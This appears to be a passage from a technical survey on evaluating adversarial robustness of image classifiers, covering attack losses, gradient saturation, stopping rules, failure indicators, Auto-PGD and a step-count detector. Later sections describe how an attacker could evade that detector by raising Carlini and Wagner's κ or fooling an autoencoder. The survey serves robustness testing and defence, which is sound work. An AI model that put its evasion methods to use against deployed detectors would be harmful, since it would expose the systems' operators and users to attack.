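| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| CIFAR-10, MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 47.05 | 39.76 |
| CIFAR-100, progressive hardening | 26.18 | 26.69 | 27.26 | 25.24 | 25.16 | 24.57 |
| MNIST, fast adversarial training | 86.82 | 86.96 | 87.42 | 86.60 | 86.59 | 82.93 |
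| ImageNet, adversarial training | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 30.06 | 30.08 | 29.22 |

On the saturated network in the first row, the margin loss and both versions of MIFPE come within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, while DLR leaves a gap of more than 5 points. This could be because DLR separates the wrong classes before it lowers the correct one, as described above, but nobody has tested that explanation.

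The same study included GAMA-PGD, which also uses a margin loss. A margin loss avoids saturation only if it uses logits, and GAMA-PGD computes its margin from softmax probabilities. It did well on most models but left the first network at 79.69%, as bad as cross-entropy.

T-MIFPE beat plain cross-entropy on 29 of the 30 models and was 0.01 points worse on the other. It never beat MIFPE by more than 0.2 points, as expected from the small difference in their coefficients, and was slightly weaker than MIFPE on ImageNet. Yu and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, so their analysis of targeted attacks remains untested.

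### The case for cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is much weaker than the margin loss only where it has saturated. In the same comparison, it was stronger on 12 of the 30 models, including all five MNIST models, although never by more than a point. Its gradient combines all the wrong classes, weighted by probability, so the direction changes smoothly when two of them have similar probabilities. The third-ranked class still influences the step and may be the easiest to reach.

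In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak and colleagues (2020) compared attack losses on ImageNet and found that cross-entropy optimised more quickly than a logit loss but explored a more restricted set of solutions. The speed matters if the attacker can run only a few steps. The success of MIFPE suggests that attacks should keep the way cross-entropy combines classes and correct the scale of the logits.

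### Targeted attacks meant to transfer

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network, called the surrogate. If the target class scores only slightly above the others on the surrogate, it often won't be the top class on the real network, whose decision boundaries differ. The attacker therefore needs to keep increasing the target's lead after the attack succeeds on the surrogate, but the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes at that stage.

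*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2021) replaced cross-entropy with the target's logit alone. The gradient is then $\nabla_x z_t$, with no factor that shrinks as the surrogate becomes more confident. With enough iterations, this simple attack was competitive with methods that train an additional model for each target class. Earlier comparisons ran the attacks for too few iterations to show this.

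*Logit Margin Matters* kept cross-entropy but divided the logits by either a constant temperature or a margin that adapts during the attack. Both let the target logit's lead over the other logits keep growing, and the resulting examples transferred better.

Transfer attacks commonly take sign steps, which ignore gradient magnitude, so a smaller gradient cannot by itself explain why cross-entropy does worse. Rounding may be part of the explanation. In float32, the target's gradient entry, $1 - p_t$, becomes zero at a combined margin of about 17, and from then on the attack lowers the competing classes without raising the target. Direction probably matters as well, because cross-entropy concentrates on whichever competitor is currently closest on the surrogate, and a different network may have a different closest competitor.

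### A defence that resisted cross-entropy but not DLR

*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents ConjMask, a training method that makes networks look robust to attacks that use one loss and defenceless against attacks that use another. ConjMask fine-tunes an ordinary trained network. Whenever the network misclassifies a training image, or has a confidence below 0.2, the method finds the pixels where the product of pixel value and loss gradient is largest. It partly replaces these pixels with random values and trains on the altered image. At test time the network receives unaltered images.

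The researchers attacked the networks on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. LogitReg is an extra training penalty on the variance of the logits.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ConjMask | 85.27 | 77.55 | 77.02 | 1.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask | 83.91 | 69.10 | 68.28 | 0.20 |
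| ViT-Tiny, ConjMask | 71.49 | 39.19 | 29.49 | 13.96 |
| ResNet-18, ConjMask and LogitReg | 87.64 | 62.71 | 36.92 | 43.29 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ConjMask and LogitReg | 81.18 | 48.48 | 21.89 | 28.36 |

In the first row, DLR found adversarial examples for nearly every image, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 1.28%. The cross-entropy attack gave a figure 76 points higher because it missed adversarial examples that DLR found, which means the cross-entropy gradient is masked by Goodfellow's definition. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to separate "geometry channels" for the two losses and stress that the deployed network contains no mechanism for hiding gradients, but gradient masking doesn't require one. They describe the results as a test of their theory and don't present ConjMask as a complete defence.

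Saturation is a plausible cause. PGD and Auto-PGD give almost the same accuracy under cross-entropy on the two convolutional networks, as they did on Atzmon and colleagues' network, where most inputs did not move. Adding LogitReg, which discourages large logits, lowered the ResNet's accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy from 77.02% to 36.92%, as we would expect if large logits had been shrinking the gradient.

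Saturation cannot explain everything, though, because LogitReg also raised the ResNet's accuracy from 1.28% to 43.29% under DLR, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Either the extra training moved the decision boundary away from the images, or it created a new fault that affects DLR. In the fourth row, PGD and Auto-PGD differ by 26 points with the same loss, which suggests that attacks on this network are still far from reliable.

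The published results include neither logit margins nor counts of zero gradients, so they don't establish the cause. Dividing the ResNet's logits by 100 and repeating the cross-entropy attack would largely settle the question for the first row. If accuracy fell to a few percent, saturation was responsible. If it stayed near 77%, the gradient is probably nonzero but misleading, and an attack with the plain margin loss would show whether DLR succeeded only because its gradient points in a different direction.

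### Which losses to run

For a classifier with two classes, the margin loss on logits is enough, because the gradient of MIFPE has the same sign as the margin loss gradient at every pixel, and DLR without its denominator is the margin loss. With three or more classes, a tester should run both the margin loss and MIFPE, and add ordinary cross-entropy if the checks in the previous section found usable gradients. With four or more classes, targeted DLR is also worth adding. An attack meant to transfer to another network should use the target class's logit or rescaled cross-entropy as its loss.

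An input should count as robust only if it withstands all of these attacks. Combining them cannot exaggerate the classifier's weakness, because an adversarial example is valid whichever loss found it. For the ResNet trained with LogitReg, the combined accuracy is at most 36.92%, and it is lower if cross-entropy and DLR succeed on different images.

AutoAttack applies the same principle with attacks that differ in more than their loss. It runs Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on targeted DLR for nine target classes, a targeted attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, and the gradient-free Square Attack with 5,000 queries. Its advantage is clearest on the network with MMA training, a form of adversarial training that tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary. No loss used alone reduced that network's robust accuracy below 47%, while AutoAttack reduced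 it to 39.76%. A tester with limited compute should therefore divide the iterations among several losses before using them for restarts with one loss.

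## Deciding when an iterative attack should stop

Even with a loss that works on a saturated classifier, the evaluator still has to decide how long to run the attack. If the attack stops too early, it misses adversarial examples, and the measured robust accuracy is too high. The table lists five common stopping rules, each of which saturation affects differently.

| Stopping rule | What it measures | Effect of saturation |
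|---|---|---|
| First change of label | Whether the input has crossed a decision boundary | The label stays accurate, but the attack may never reach a boundary |
| Fixed number of steps | Computation spent | Steps with a zero gradient count as much as useful ones |
| Confidence threshold | Softmax probability of the wrong class | The stored value stops at 1 while the logits keep growing |
| Required logit margin κ | The wrong class's lead in logits | The lead has no ceiling, but a given κ is easier to reach on a network with larger logits |
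| Flat loss | Recent change in the loss | A zero gradient keeps the loss flat before the attack has achieved anything |

### The first change of label

An attack that measures robust accuracy can stop as soon as the predicted label changes, because one adversarial example within the perturbation budget is enough to count that input as misclassified. Saturation doesn't affect this rule, since the predicted label depends only on which logit is largest.

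An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the input barely across the decision boundary. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding can move the input back across the boundary. Carlini and Wagner rounded all their finished images. When rounding weakened an example, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which never failed. If a real attacker would have to submit an image file, the tester should check the label after rounding.

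DeepFool stops at the first adversarial example it finds, which is rarely the closest one. Pintor, Roli and colleagues designed an attack that continues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021). The attack sets the perturbation budget from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary until it first succeeds. After that, it shrinks the budget by a small fraction whenever the current input is adversarial, enlarges it by a small fraction whenever it is not, and stores the smallest successful perturbation. The fraction decreases during the run, so the input settles close to the boundary. The attack uses the margin loss.

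### Why confidence stops being informative

An attacker who wants more than a misclassification might continue until the wrong class reaches a confidence such as 0.99. This rule works at moderate values because confidence corresponds directly to the wrong class's combined margin over all the others. A confidence of 0.99 means a margin of 4.6, and 0.999 means 6.9. But once the margin exceeds about 17, float32 stores the confidence as exactly 1, and the attacker can't use any confidence threshold to distinguish an attack that has just reached this point from one that has gone much further.

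Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, showed that an attack can keep increasing the target logit long after confidence reaches 1. They started from a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as an arctic fox with confidence 0.99, and repeatedly changed it along the gradient of the logit for "radio". The only limit on the change was that pixel values had to stay valid. Three of the resulting images all had a confidence of 1, but their top logits were about 100, 500 and 4,000. Among natural images in the ImageNet validation set, the largest logit for any class was about 52, and the largest for "radio" was about 23.

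Confidence therefore cannot rank these images, although the attack had pushed some of them much further than others. It also can't show how far they lie past the decision boundary. For that, even the logits are not enough, because a network with steep gradients can produce a large logit lead over a short distance. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, use a linear estimate like DeepFool's, which divides a logit gap by the size of its gradient. For an image that the network assigns to a wrong class $t$, the corresponding $\ell_\infty$ distance back to the boundary with the correct class $y$ is about

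$$\frac{z_t - z_y}{\|\nabla_x (z_t - z_y)\|_1},$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

Shafahi and colleagues applied the formula in the other direction, to predict how large a change would make the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 8/255, it predicted that 54.97% of images would still be classified correctly, and 55.57% were after a single-step attack on the margin loss. For an adversarially trained MNIST network and a budget of 0.3, it predicted 56.73%, but the actual figure was 95.41%. The estimate is useful close to the decision boundary but can be badly wrong farther away, where most images with extreme logits would be.

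### Raising two wrong classes together

Confidence can also stay low while an attack makes an example stronger. Suppose the attack raises two wrong classes, $a$ and $b$, far above all the others. The remaining classes then contribute almost nothing to the softmax, and the confidence is

$$p_a \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_a - z_b)}}.$$

The confidence is 0.5 if the two logits are equal and 0.6 if the logit of $a$ is 0.4 higher. Logits of 300.4 and 300 for two wrong classes and 20 for the correct class therefore give a confidence of only 0.6, although the correct class's logit is about 280 lower than the other two.

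Ozbulak and colleagues produced such examples by adding the gradients of two wrong classes' logits at every step, with more weight on the class with lower confidence. They built about 2,000 of them on one network, VGG-16, and tested them on ResNet-50. As the attack continued, more of the examples fooled ResNet-50, but their average confidence on VGG-16 stayed near 0.6. With a single target class, confidence rose to 1 almost immediately, so it could not be used to measure further progress. Confidence did not track the improvement in transfer in either case, though part of that improvement may come from larger changes to the image, since the perturbations had no size limit.

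A confidence threshold of 0.99 would never have stopped the two-class attack, and ranking by confidence would have placed its examples below ordinary ones that transfer less well. For an untargeted attack, a better measure is $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, the strongest wrong class's lead over the correct class, because a second strong wrong class does not reduce it.

### Requiring a logit margin

Carlini and Wagner's confidence parameter κ sets the target class's required lead in logits, so it still works after the softmax has saturated. Once the target class leads by κ, the gradient of the loss becomes zero, leaving only the distance term, which pulls the input back toward the original. If the lead drops below κ, the loss pushes the input toward the target class again. The search therefore settles where the target leads by about κ, though the optimiser keeps running. Carlini and Wagner set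 κ to 0 when looking for the smallest change. Attackers choose larger values for examples that must transfer to another network or get past a detector.

The same lead of κ over every other class can correspond to a range of confidences. With a thousand classes, a lead of 5 gives a confidence of 0.13 if all the other classes are tied, and 0.993 if all but one of them have negligible probability. The targeted form of the loss also counts the other wrong classes as competitors, so in the example with logits of 300.4, 300 and 20, the target's lead is only 0.4 even though it leads the correct class by 280.4.

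How strict a given κ is also depends on the scale of the logits. Defensive distillation made the logits about 80 times as large in Carlini and Wagner's experiments, so a κ of 20 would be demanding for their ordinary network but almost negligible for the distilled one. To compare networks, a tester can set κ to a fixed multiple of each network's median logit margin on clean inputs. This corrects for overall scale, though not for differences in how steeply the logits change with the input.

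A positive κ is unsuitable for measuring robust accuracy. If κ is 5 and a wrong class can lead the true class by at most 3 within the budget, the attack will report failure even though the classifier can be made to misclassify the input.

### When a flat loss means that nothing has happened

General-purpose optimisers often stop when the loss no longer improves. The gradient is zero at a true optimum, but on a saturated classifier it can also be zero at the starting point. Carlini and Wagner found that an early targeted attack using L-BFGS made no progress on a distilled network and terminated. The same attack did not fail when it used their margin loss. A targeted attack normally has a full-sized gradient at the start, but if a program computes the softmax and then the logarithm as separate steps, the target probability can round to 0, and then no usable gradient reaches the input.

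The value at which the loss flattens helps indicate why it stopped changing. In an untargeted attack, a cross-entropy loss that stays at 0 means that the classifier still assigns the correct class a probability of about 1 and the attack has achieved nothing. In a targeted attack, a loss of 0 means that the attack has fully succeeded. At other values, the input may have reached the best point within the budget, or it may be jumping back and forth because the steps are too large.

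In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues define a test for whether an attack had converged when it stopped. The test tracks the best loss found up to each iteration, then divides the improvement over the last 10 iterations by the improvement over the whole run. A result of at least 1% means the attack was still making progress and may have needed more steps. The test raised no warning on a distilled network where the attack had left an apparent robust accuracy of 95%. If the loss never changes, both improvements are zero, so the test detects no recent progress and doesn't flag the attack, even though it never made any progress at all.

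The mean loss over many inputs can also stay almost constant while a few inputs are still approaching the decision boundary. Recording the loss for each input avoids this problem. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* treats the levelling-off of the mean loss as a sign that 20 steps of PGD were enough. It also argues that similar loss curves can conceal very different robustness, but its evidence compares losses and accuracies from attacks with different budgets. The evidence comes from two small networks that classify images of clothing, one trained against a budget of 0.1 and the other against 0.2. Their mean final losses differed by only 0.052 under attacks with a budget of 0.1, while their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24% under attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1 the accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar losses went with similar accuracies.

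### Six indicators of attack failure

The convergence test is one of six indicators that Pintor and colleagues propose. The others detect problems that can make an attack stop without a useful result.

| Indicator | Warning condition | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component in the gradient calculation, or use logits |
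| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The last point is not adversarial but an earlier one was | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving in the last 10 iterations | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The example fools the substitute model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
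| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues check for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on a small random sample before the main attack, because either problem would waste the full run. After the attack, they check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. They then apply the remedies and repeat the attack on the affected inputs. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators is triggered, they try an unlimited budget.

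They applied this procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The table gives robust accuracy under the original attack, the corrected attack, and Auto-PGD with two losses.

| Defence | Original | Corrected | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, which makes the loss very irregular | 67% | 9% | 35% | 28% |
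| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a detector | 77% | 1% | 3% | 68% |
| JPEG compression, with an added output layer | 74% | 1% | 51% | 70% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, a detector | 75% | 3% | 2% | 20% |

Only some of these failures were related to the number of steps. The original attack on the ensemble used 10 steps, and the convergence test gave a warning for every image. Running 100 steps reduced the accuracy from 48% to 0%. The original attack on the detector in the fifth row used 50 steps, each proportional in size to the raw gradient, which was very small. Rescaling the gradient and running 100 steps reduced the accuracy from 77% to 1%. More steps would not have helped on the distilled network, because the gradient was unavailable at the first step.

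The silent-success indicator detects a simpler mistake, which is returning the last point of a run when an earlier point fooled the classifier and the last one did not. Pintor and colleagues found this mistake in the PGD implementations of four popular software libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). For k-Winners-Take-All it happened on 23% of the images, so returning the best point would by itself have removed about a third of the apparent robustness. For the random transformations it happened on 33%, roughly as many images as the original attack had counted as robust. Some of those successes may have been luck, since that defence's output for the same image varies.

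Implementation errors of this kind are common. *AttackBench* compared more than 100 attack implementations and found problems that kept many of them from reaching better solutions or from running at all.

The unconstrained-failure indicator is harder to interpret. It flagged all six recent robust classifiers that Pintor and colleagues tested, and they conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. This fits the earlier finding that AutoAttack lowers the MMA-trained network's accuracy well below the results of any single loss. For a network by Carmon and colleagues, the unlimited cross-entropy attack failed on four of ten images, but by 2021 the strongest evaluation had lowered the network's claimed robust accuracy only from 62.5% to 59.5%. A failure at an unlimited budget shows that the attack has a fault, but the fault may have little effect at the budget of interest.

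### How Auto-PGD changes its step size

Auto-PGD addresses two of these problems by keeping the best point and adjusting the step size to the progress of the attack. The tester chooses only the total number of iterations, $N$. Croce and Hein set the first step size to $2\varepsilon$, so that the attack can cross the whole allowed region. Each update combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous movement. The algorithm reviews its progress at checkpoints $p_j N$, rounded up, where

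$$p_0 = 0, \quad p_1 = 0.22, \quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06).$$

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals become shorter because it takes less time to tell whether small steps are working.

At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size and returns to its best point if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss. It does the same if the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then. This second condition catches an attack that cycles, in which most steps can raise the loss without exceeding the earlier best. Halving at all eight checkpoints would reduce the step size from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/128$.

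Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size levels off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD (see the first section). This held for all seven step sizes they tried, from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/100$. When they gave Auto-PGD more iterations, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because it spent longer exploring with large steps.

Auto-PGD's step-size schedule usually helps, but not always. Across 43 models, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD variants on 32 with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The exceptions were mainly models with masked gradients, where a constant step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best.

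The checkpoints depend on $N$, so the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a complete 100-iteration run. A tester who wants to know whether more iterations would help must therefore start again with a larger $N$. The program should also store any adversarial example it finds, because under cross-entropy the network may still classify the highest-loss point correctly.

### An attack with too few steps

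Shafahi and colleagues proposed logit squeezing as a replacement for adversarial training that requires less computation. A CIFAR-10 network trained with logit squeezing and random noise on the images classified 90.49% of clean images correctly. They attacked this network using PGD on the margin loss with a budget of 8/255, increasing the number of steps. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how many percentage points accuracy fell each time the number of steps doubled.

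| Steps | Robust accuracy | Fall per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% | – |
| 40 | 45.33% | 4.4 |
| 100 | 42.36% | 2.2 |
| 400 | 41.58% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 40.94% | 0.5 |

Shafahi and colleagues describe the fall as slight and take it as evidence that the network does not obstruct the attack. But the fall changes their main comparison. At 20 steps, logit squeezing appeared to be about three points better than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had an accuracy of 46.90% under the same loss. At 1,000 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy was 40.94%, well below that 20-step figure, and Shafahi and colleagues accept that it is less robust than the adversarially trained network under such strong attacks. Accuracy was still falling slowly at 1,000 steps, so even 40.94% may be too high.

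On CIFAR-100, the same number of attack steps can be enough for one network and too few for another. Under a cross-entropy attack, the accuracy of a squeezed network fell from 37.08% at 7 steps to 30.91% at 20, 26.47% at 100 and 26.00% at 200. At the same step counts, the accuracy of the adversarially trained network was 20.08%, 17.08%, 16.49% and 16.50%. Stopping at 20 steps overstated the squeezed network's accuracy by at least 4.9 points, but the adversarially trained network's by only about 0.6.

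Restarting the attack from other random points was less effective than running it longer. On the CIFAR-10 network, nine starts of the 20-step attack on cross-entropy lowered accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%, using 180 steps in total. A single 100-step run on the margin loss lowered accuracy by 7.4 points more than a 20-step run did. The two experiments used different losses, so the comparison is rough.

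Numerical saturation is unlikely to explain this, since the training penalised large logits. The network also passed the test with an unlimited budget, where 200 steps reduced its accuracy to 0. An attack can therefore have working gradients and pass that test but use too few steps at the budget that matters.

### Steps too small to use the budget

The number of steps in an attack means little unless the step size is also known. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) varied the step size of a 10-step PGD attack on a small network that detects malicious internet traffic. They wanted to explain their earlier finding that PGD was weaker than the fast gradient sign method, although PGD repeats the same kind of step and should be stronger. They averaged the network's accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

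| Attack | Largest possible movement per feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step size 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step size 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step size 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step size 0.05 | 0.50, limited by the budget | 0.679 |
| PGD, step size 0.10 | 1.00, limited by the budget | 0.674 |
| Single step | The full budget | 0.713 |

With a step size of 0.02 or less, ten steps from the original input cannot reach the edge of the largest budget, whereas the single-step attack always does. PGD became the stronger attack only when its steps were large enough to use the whole budget. The results come from one run with a fixed random seed, but they fall steadily as the step size increases, as expected from this explanation.

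Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, not the budget of 0.30 that Rajhans and Khawarev report. They also blame clipping at the small budgets, but clipping is harmless there because it leaves the input at the edge of the budget. They regard the effect as specific to normalised tabular data, although the same arithmetic applies to images.

One recommendation is to set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. A feature can then reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout the run, which leaves no room to correct an early mistake. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* used 20 steps of a quarter of the budget, so its attack could travel five times the budget in total and reverse direction several times.

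### A stopping procedure

Before the main run, the tester should confirm on a sample of inputs that the gradient is nonzero and that the attack changes the input. Running more steps will not reveal a missing gradient, because an attack that never changes the input gives the same accuracy after 20 steps as after 2,000 and so appears to have converged.

The program should check the predicted label after every step and record each input's first success and the step at which it occurred. If the goal is to measure robust accuracy, it can then drop that input and use the remaining computation on the others. Otherwise, it should continue and keep the best point it finds. For a minimum-norm attack, this is the adversarial example closest to the original input. For a transfer attack, it is the adversarial example on which the wrong class has the largest lead over the correct class or, if the attack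 is targeted, on which the target class has the largest lead over all other classes.

The tester should then double the number of steps and repeat the attack on the inputs that survived. Inputs that were successfully attacked in an earlier run still count as errors, so accuracy can only fall or stay the same. The tester can stop when two consecutive doublings each lower accuracy by no more than changing the random start would. Requiring two doublings guards against stopping during a temporary pause in progress, like the one in the CIFAR-10 results, where accuracy fell at least as fast after 400 steps as just before. At the final step count, the tester should also try a larger and a smaller step size, since a badly chosen one can make accuracy level off too early.

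A report should state the loss, the step size or schedule, and the number and type of starting points alongside every step count. For the squeezed CIFAR-10 network, "20-step PGD" gives 52.30% with cross-entropy and 49.73% with the margin loss. When comparing different attacks, the report should also state how many times each one evaluates the network, because some attacks do so several times per iteration. Pintor and colleagues therefore chose the number of steps for each attack in their comparison of minimum-norm attacks so that it made at least 1,000 evaluations.

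## Detecting adversarial inputs by counting attack steps

A defender can detect adversarial inputs by running a counter-attack on every incoming input and rejecting those whose label changes within a few steps. If an attack has only just pushed an image across a decision boundary, a second attack should be able to push it back quickly, whereas an ordinary image usually takes many more steps to change label. This method assumes that a high step count means the boundary is far away, but on a saturated classifier it may only mean that the counter-attack has no gradient to follow.

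### Why adversarial inputs are easy to push back

In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) attribute the difference to how the two kinds of input arise. Training lowers the loss on ordinary examples, which tends to leave similar inputs well inside their class's region. An attacker usually wants the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the attack ends just past the boundary.

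They first checked this with CLEVER, a score that estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary from the gradients at sampled points. The average score was 3.56 for 100 ordinary MNIST images, 0.11 for adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method, and 0.0004 for those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding scores were 0.39, 0.27 and 0.0005. The fast gradient sign method always uses the full budget, so its examples can land far past the boundary and look almost as robust as ordinary images.

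CLEVER is too slow to screen inputs. Computing one score took about 450 seconds for an MNIST image and 1,150 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card. It also depends on gradients, and Goodfellow showed that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance. Zhao and colleagues replaced CLEVER with the number of iterations an actual attack takes. They counted iterations instead of measuring running time because running time varies with the load on the computer.

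### From a step count to a decision

The counter-attack has to stop as soon as the label changes, since otherwise the count depends on the attack's settings and not on the input. This rules out the single-step fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner's attack was also unsuitable because it keeps searching for a smaller change after it succeeds. Zhao and colleagues kept four attacks:

- the basic iterative method with an $\ell_\infty$ limit
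- the same method with an $\ell_2$ limit
- JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time
- the boundary attack, which sees only the predicted label

They raised the iteration limit of the first two from 10 to 500 so that robust inputs could reach higher counts.

They built two kinds of detector from the counts. The nearest-neighbour detector stores the counts of 1,000 benign and 1,000 adversarial examples. For a new input, it finds the 100 stored counts closest to the input's count and rejects the input if most of those came from adversarial examples. To combine several counter-attacks, it compares lists of counts instead of single numbers.

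The Z-score detector needs only benign examples. It computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their counts, after a transformation if the counts are far from normally distributed, and converts the count $n$ of a new input to

$$z = \frac{n - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The detector rejects the input if $z$ is below a threshold $h$. Zhao and colleagues set $h = -1.28$, which cuts off the lowest 10% of a normal distribution and so rejects about 10% of benign inputs. If benign counts averaged 65 with a standard deviation of 20, for example, the detector would reject any input whose label changed in fewer than about 39 steps. When they combined all four counter-attacks, they accepted an input if at least two classified it as benign.

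A lower threshold $h$ lets more benign inputs pass, but also more adversarial ones. On MNIST, lowering $h$ from $-1$ to $-1.96$ raised the share of benign inputs that passed the combined detector from 87.5% to 97.9%, but reduced the share of adversarial inputs that it caught from 99.2% to 96.4%.

### Detection scores and false alarms

The table gives results for the $\ell_\infty$ version of the basic iterative method with the Z-score detector. The mean counts are of queries to the network.

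| Data | Mean count, adversarial | Mean count, benign | Threshold | Adversarial inputs caught | Benign inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 148 | 122 | 99.8% | at least 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 65 | 35 | 93.0% | at least 74.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 4 | 2 | 95.2% | 89.6% |

The CIFAR-10 means are far apart, but the distributions overlap enough that catching 93% of adversarial inputs meant rejecting up to 26% of benign ones. Zhao and colleagues chose that rate to match an earlier detector. It would be a serious problem in deployment, because if one input in a thousand were adversarial, the detector would reject about 280 benign inputs for every adversarial one it caught. On ImageNet the step counts are so small that a difference of one or two steps decides whether the detector rejects an input. A smaller step size would give a finer measurement.

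The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures detection without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the same counter-attack, AUROC was 0.987 to 1.0 on MNIST and 0.973 to 0.981 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it depended on the network and the attack. A network with 90.5% test accuracy gave 0.899 to 0.990, while one with 80.3% gave 0.712 for examples from the fast gradient sign method. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weaker network's benign images were also easy to attack, which left little difference to detect.

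Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, retested the Z-score detector on newly trained networks. On CIFAR-10 it caught an average of 94.0% of adversarial inputs across four attacks and accepted 86.6% of benign inputs. It caught 99.7% of examples from the basic iterative method but only 81.2% from the fast gradient sign method. Against attackers who do not know about it, the detector therefore works about as well as first reported.

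### Raising the count with κ

An attacker who knows about this detection method can push an input further past the decision boundary. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Carlini and Wagner's attack, increasing the confidence parameter κ and measuring how many steps the counter-attack needed.

| κ | Steps, MNIST | $\ell_2$ change, MNIST | Steps, CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
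| 0 | 1.01 | 1.71 | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 10.36 | 1.91 | 8.53 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 20.28 | 2.11 | 17.20 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 31.29 | 2.32 | 24.47 | 0.82 |

The count rises almost linearly with κ, by about 5 steps per unit on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10. Extending these lines suggests that the average example would reach the detector's threshold at a κ of about 9 on CIFAR-10, where the threshold is 35, and about 23 on MNIST, where it is 122. These are rough estimates because the thresholds and the κ results come from different networks.

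But a higher κ requires a larger change to the image. Raising κ from 0 to 6 doubled the size of the change on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the increase was only 36%, because even the smallest successful change was already large.

Zhao and colleagues also considered adding the step count to the attacker's loss, but dismissed this as infeasible because the count has no useful derivative and the attacker would have to run a counter-attack at every iteration. An attacker can still use the count without a derivative, by making several candidates with different values of κ and checking each one. On CIFAR-10 a check takes about as many queries as screening a benign image, roughly 65, so 20 checks would take about 1,300.

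### Adding an autoencoder or adversarial training

Zhao and colleagues accept that high-κ examples can evade the detector and propose pairing it with a defence that works best against large changes. One such defence is MagNet, which uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary images. MagNet rejects an input if the autoencoder's copy differs too much from it.

In tests on MNIST with κ from 0 to 20, the step counter caught every adversarial example up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20. The autoencoder missed about 21% at κ = 0 and none at κ = 20. No adversarial example evaded both detectors.

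The test stopped at κ = 20, about where the step counter should begin to fail, so the result offers limited reassurance. The experiment allowed an $\ell_2$ change of up to 8.4, and the change at κ = 20 was only about twice as large as at κ = 0, so the attacker had plenty of room for larger changes. Beyond κ = 20 the autoencoder might have had to catch most examples alone, and Carlini and Wagner had reported in 2017 that MagNet is not robust. The attack also made no attempt to fool the autoencoder, which an attacker could do by adding the reconstruction error to the loss, since that error, unlike the step count, is differentiable.

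On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues combined the detector with an adversarially trained network and limited the $\ell_2$ change to 1.6. Without the detector, the attack succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0, on 21% at κ = 10 and on none at κ = 15 or higher. With the detector, the attack's success rate was 0% at κ = 0 and at most 3% at every other κ.

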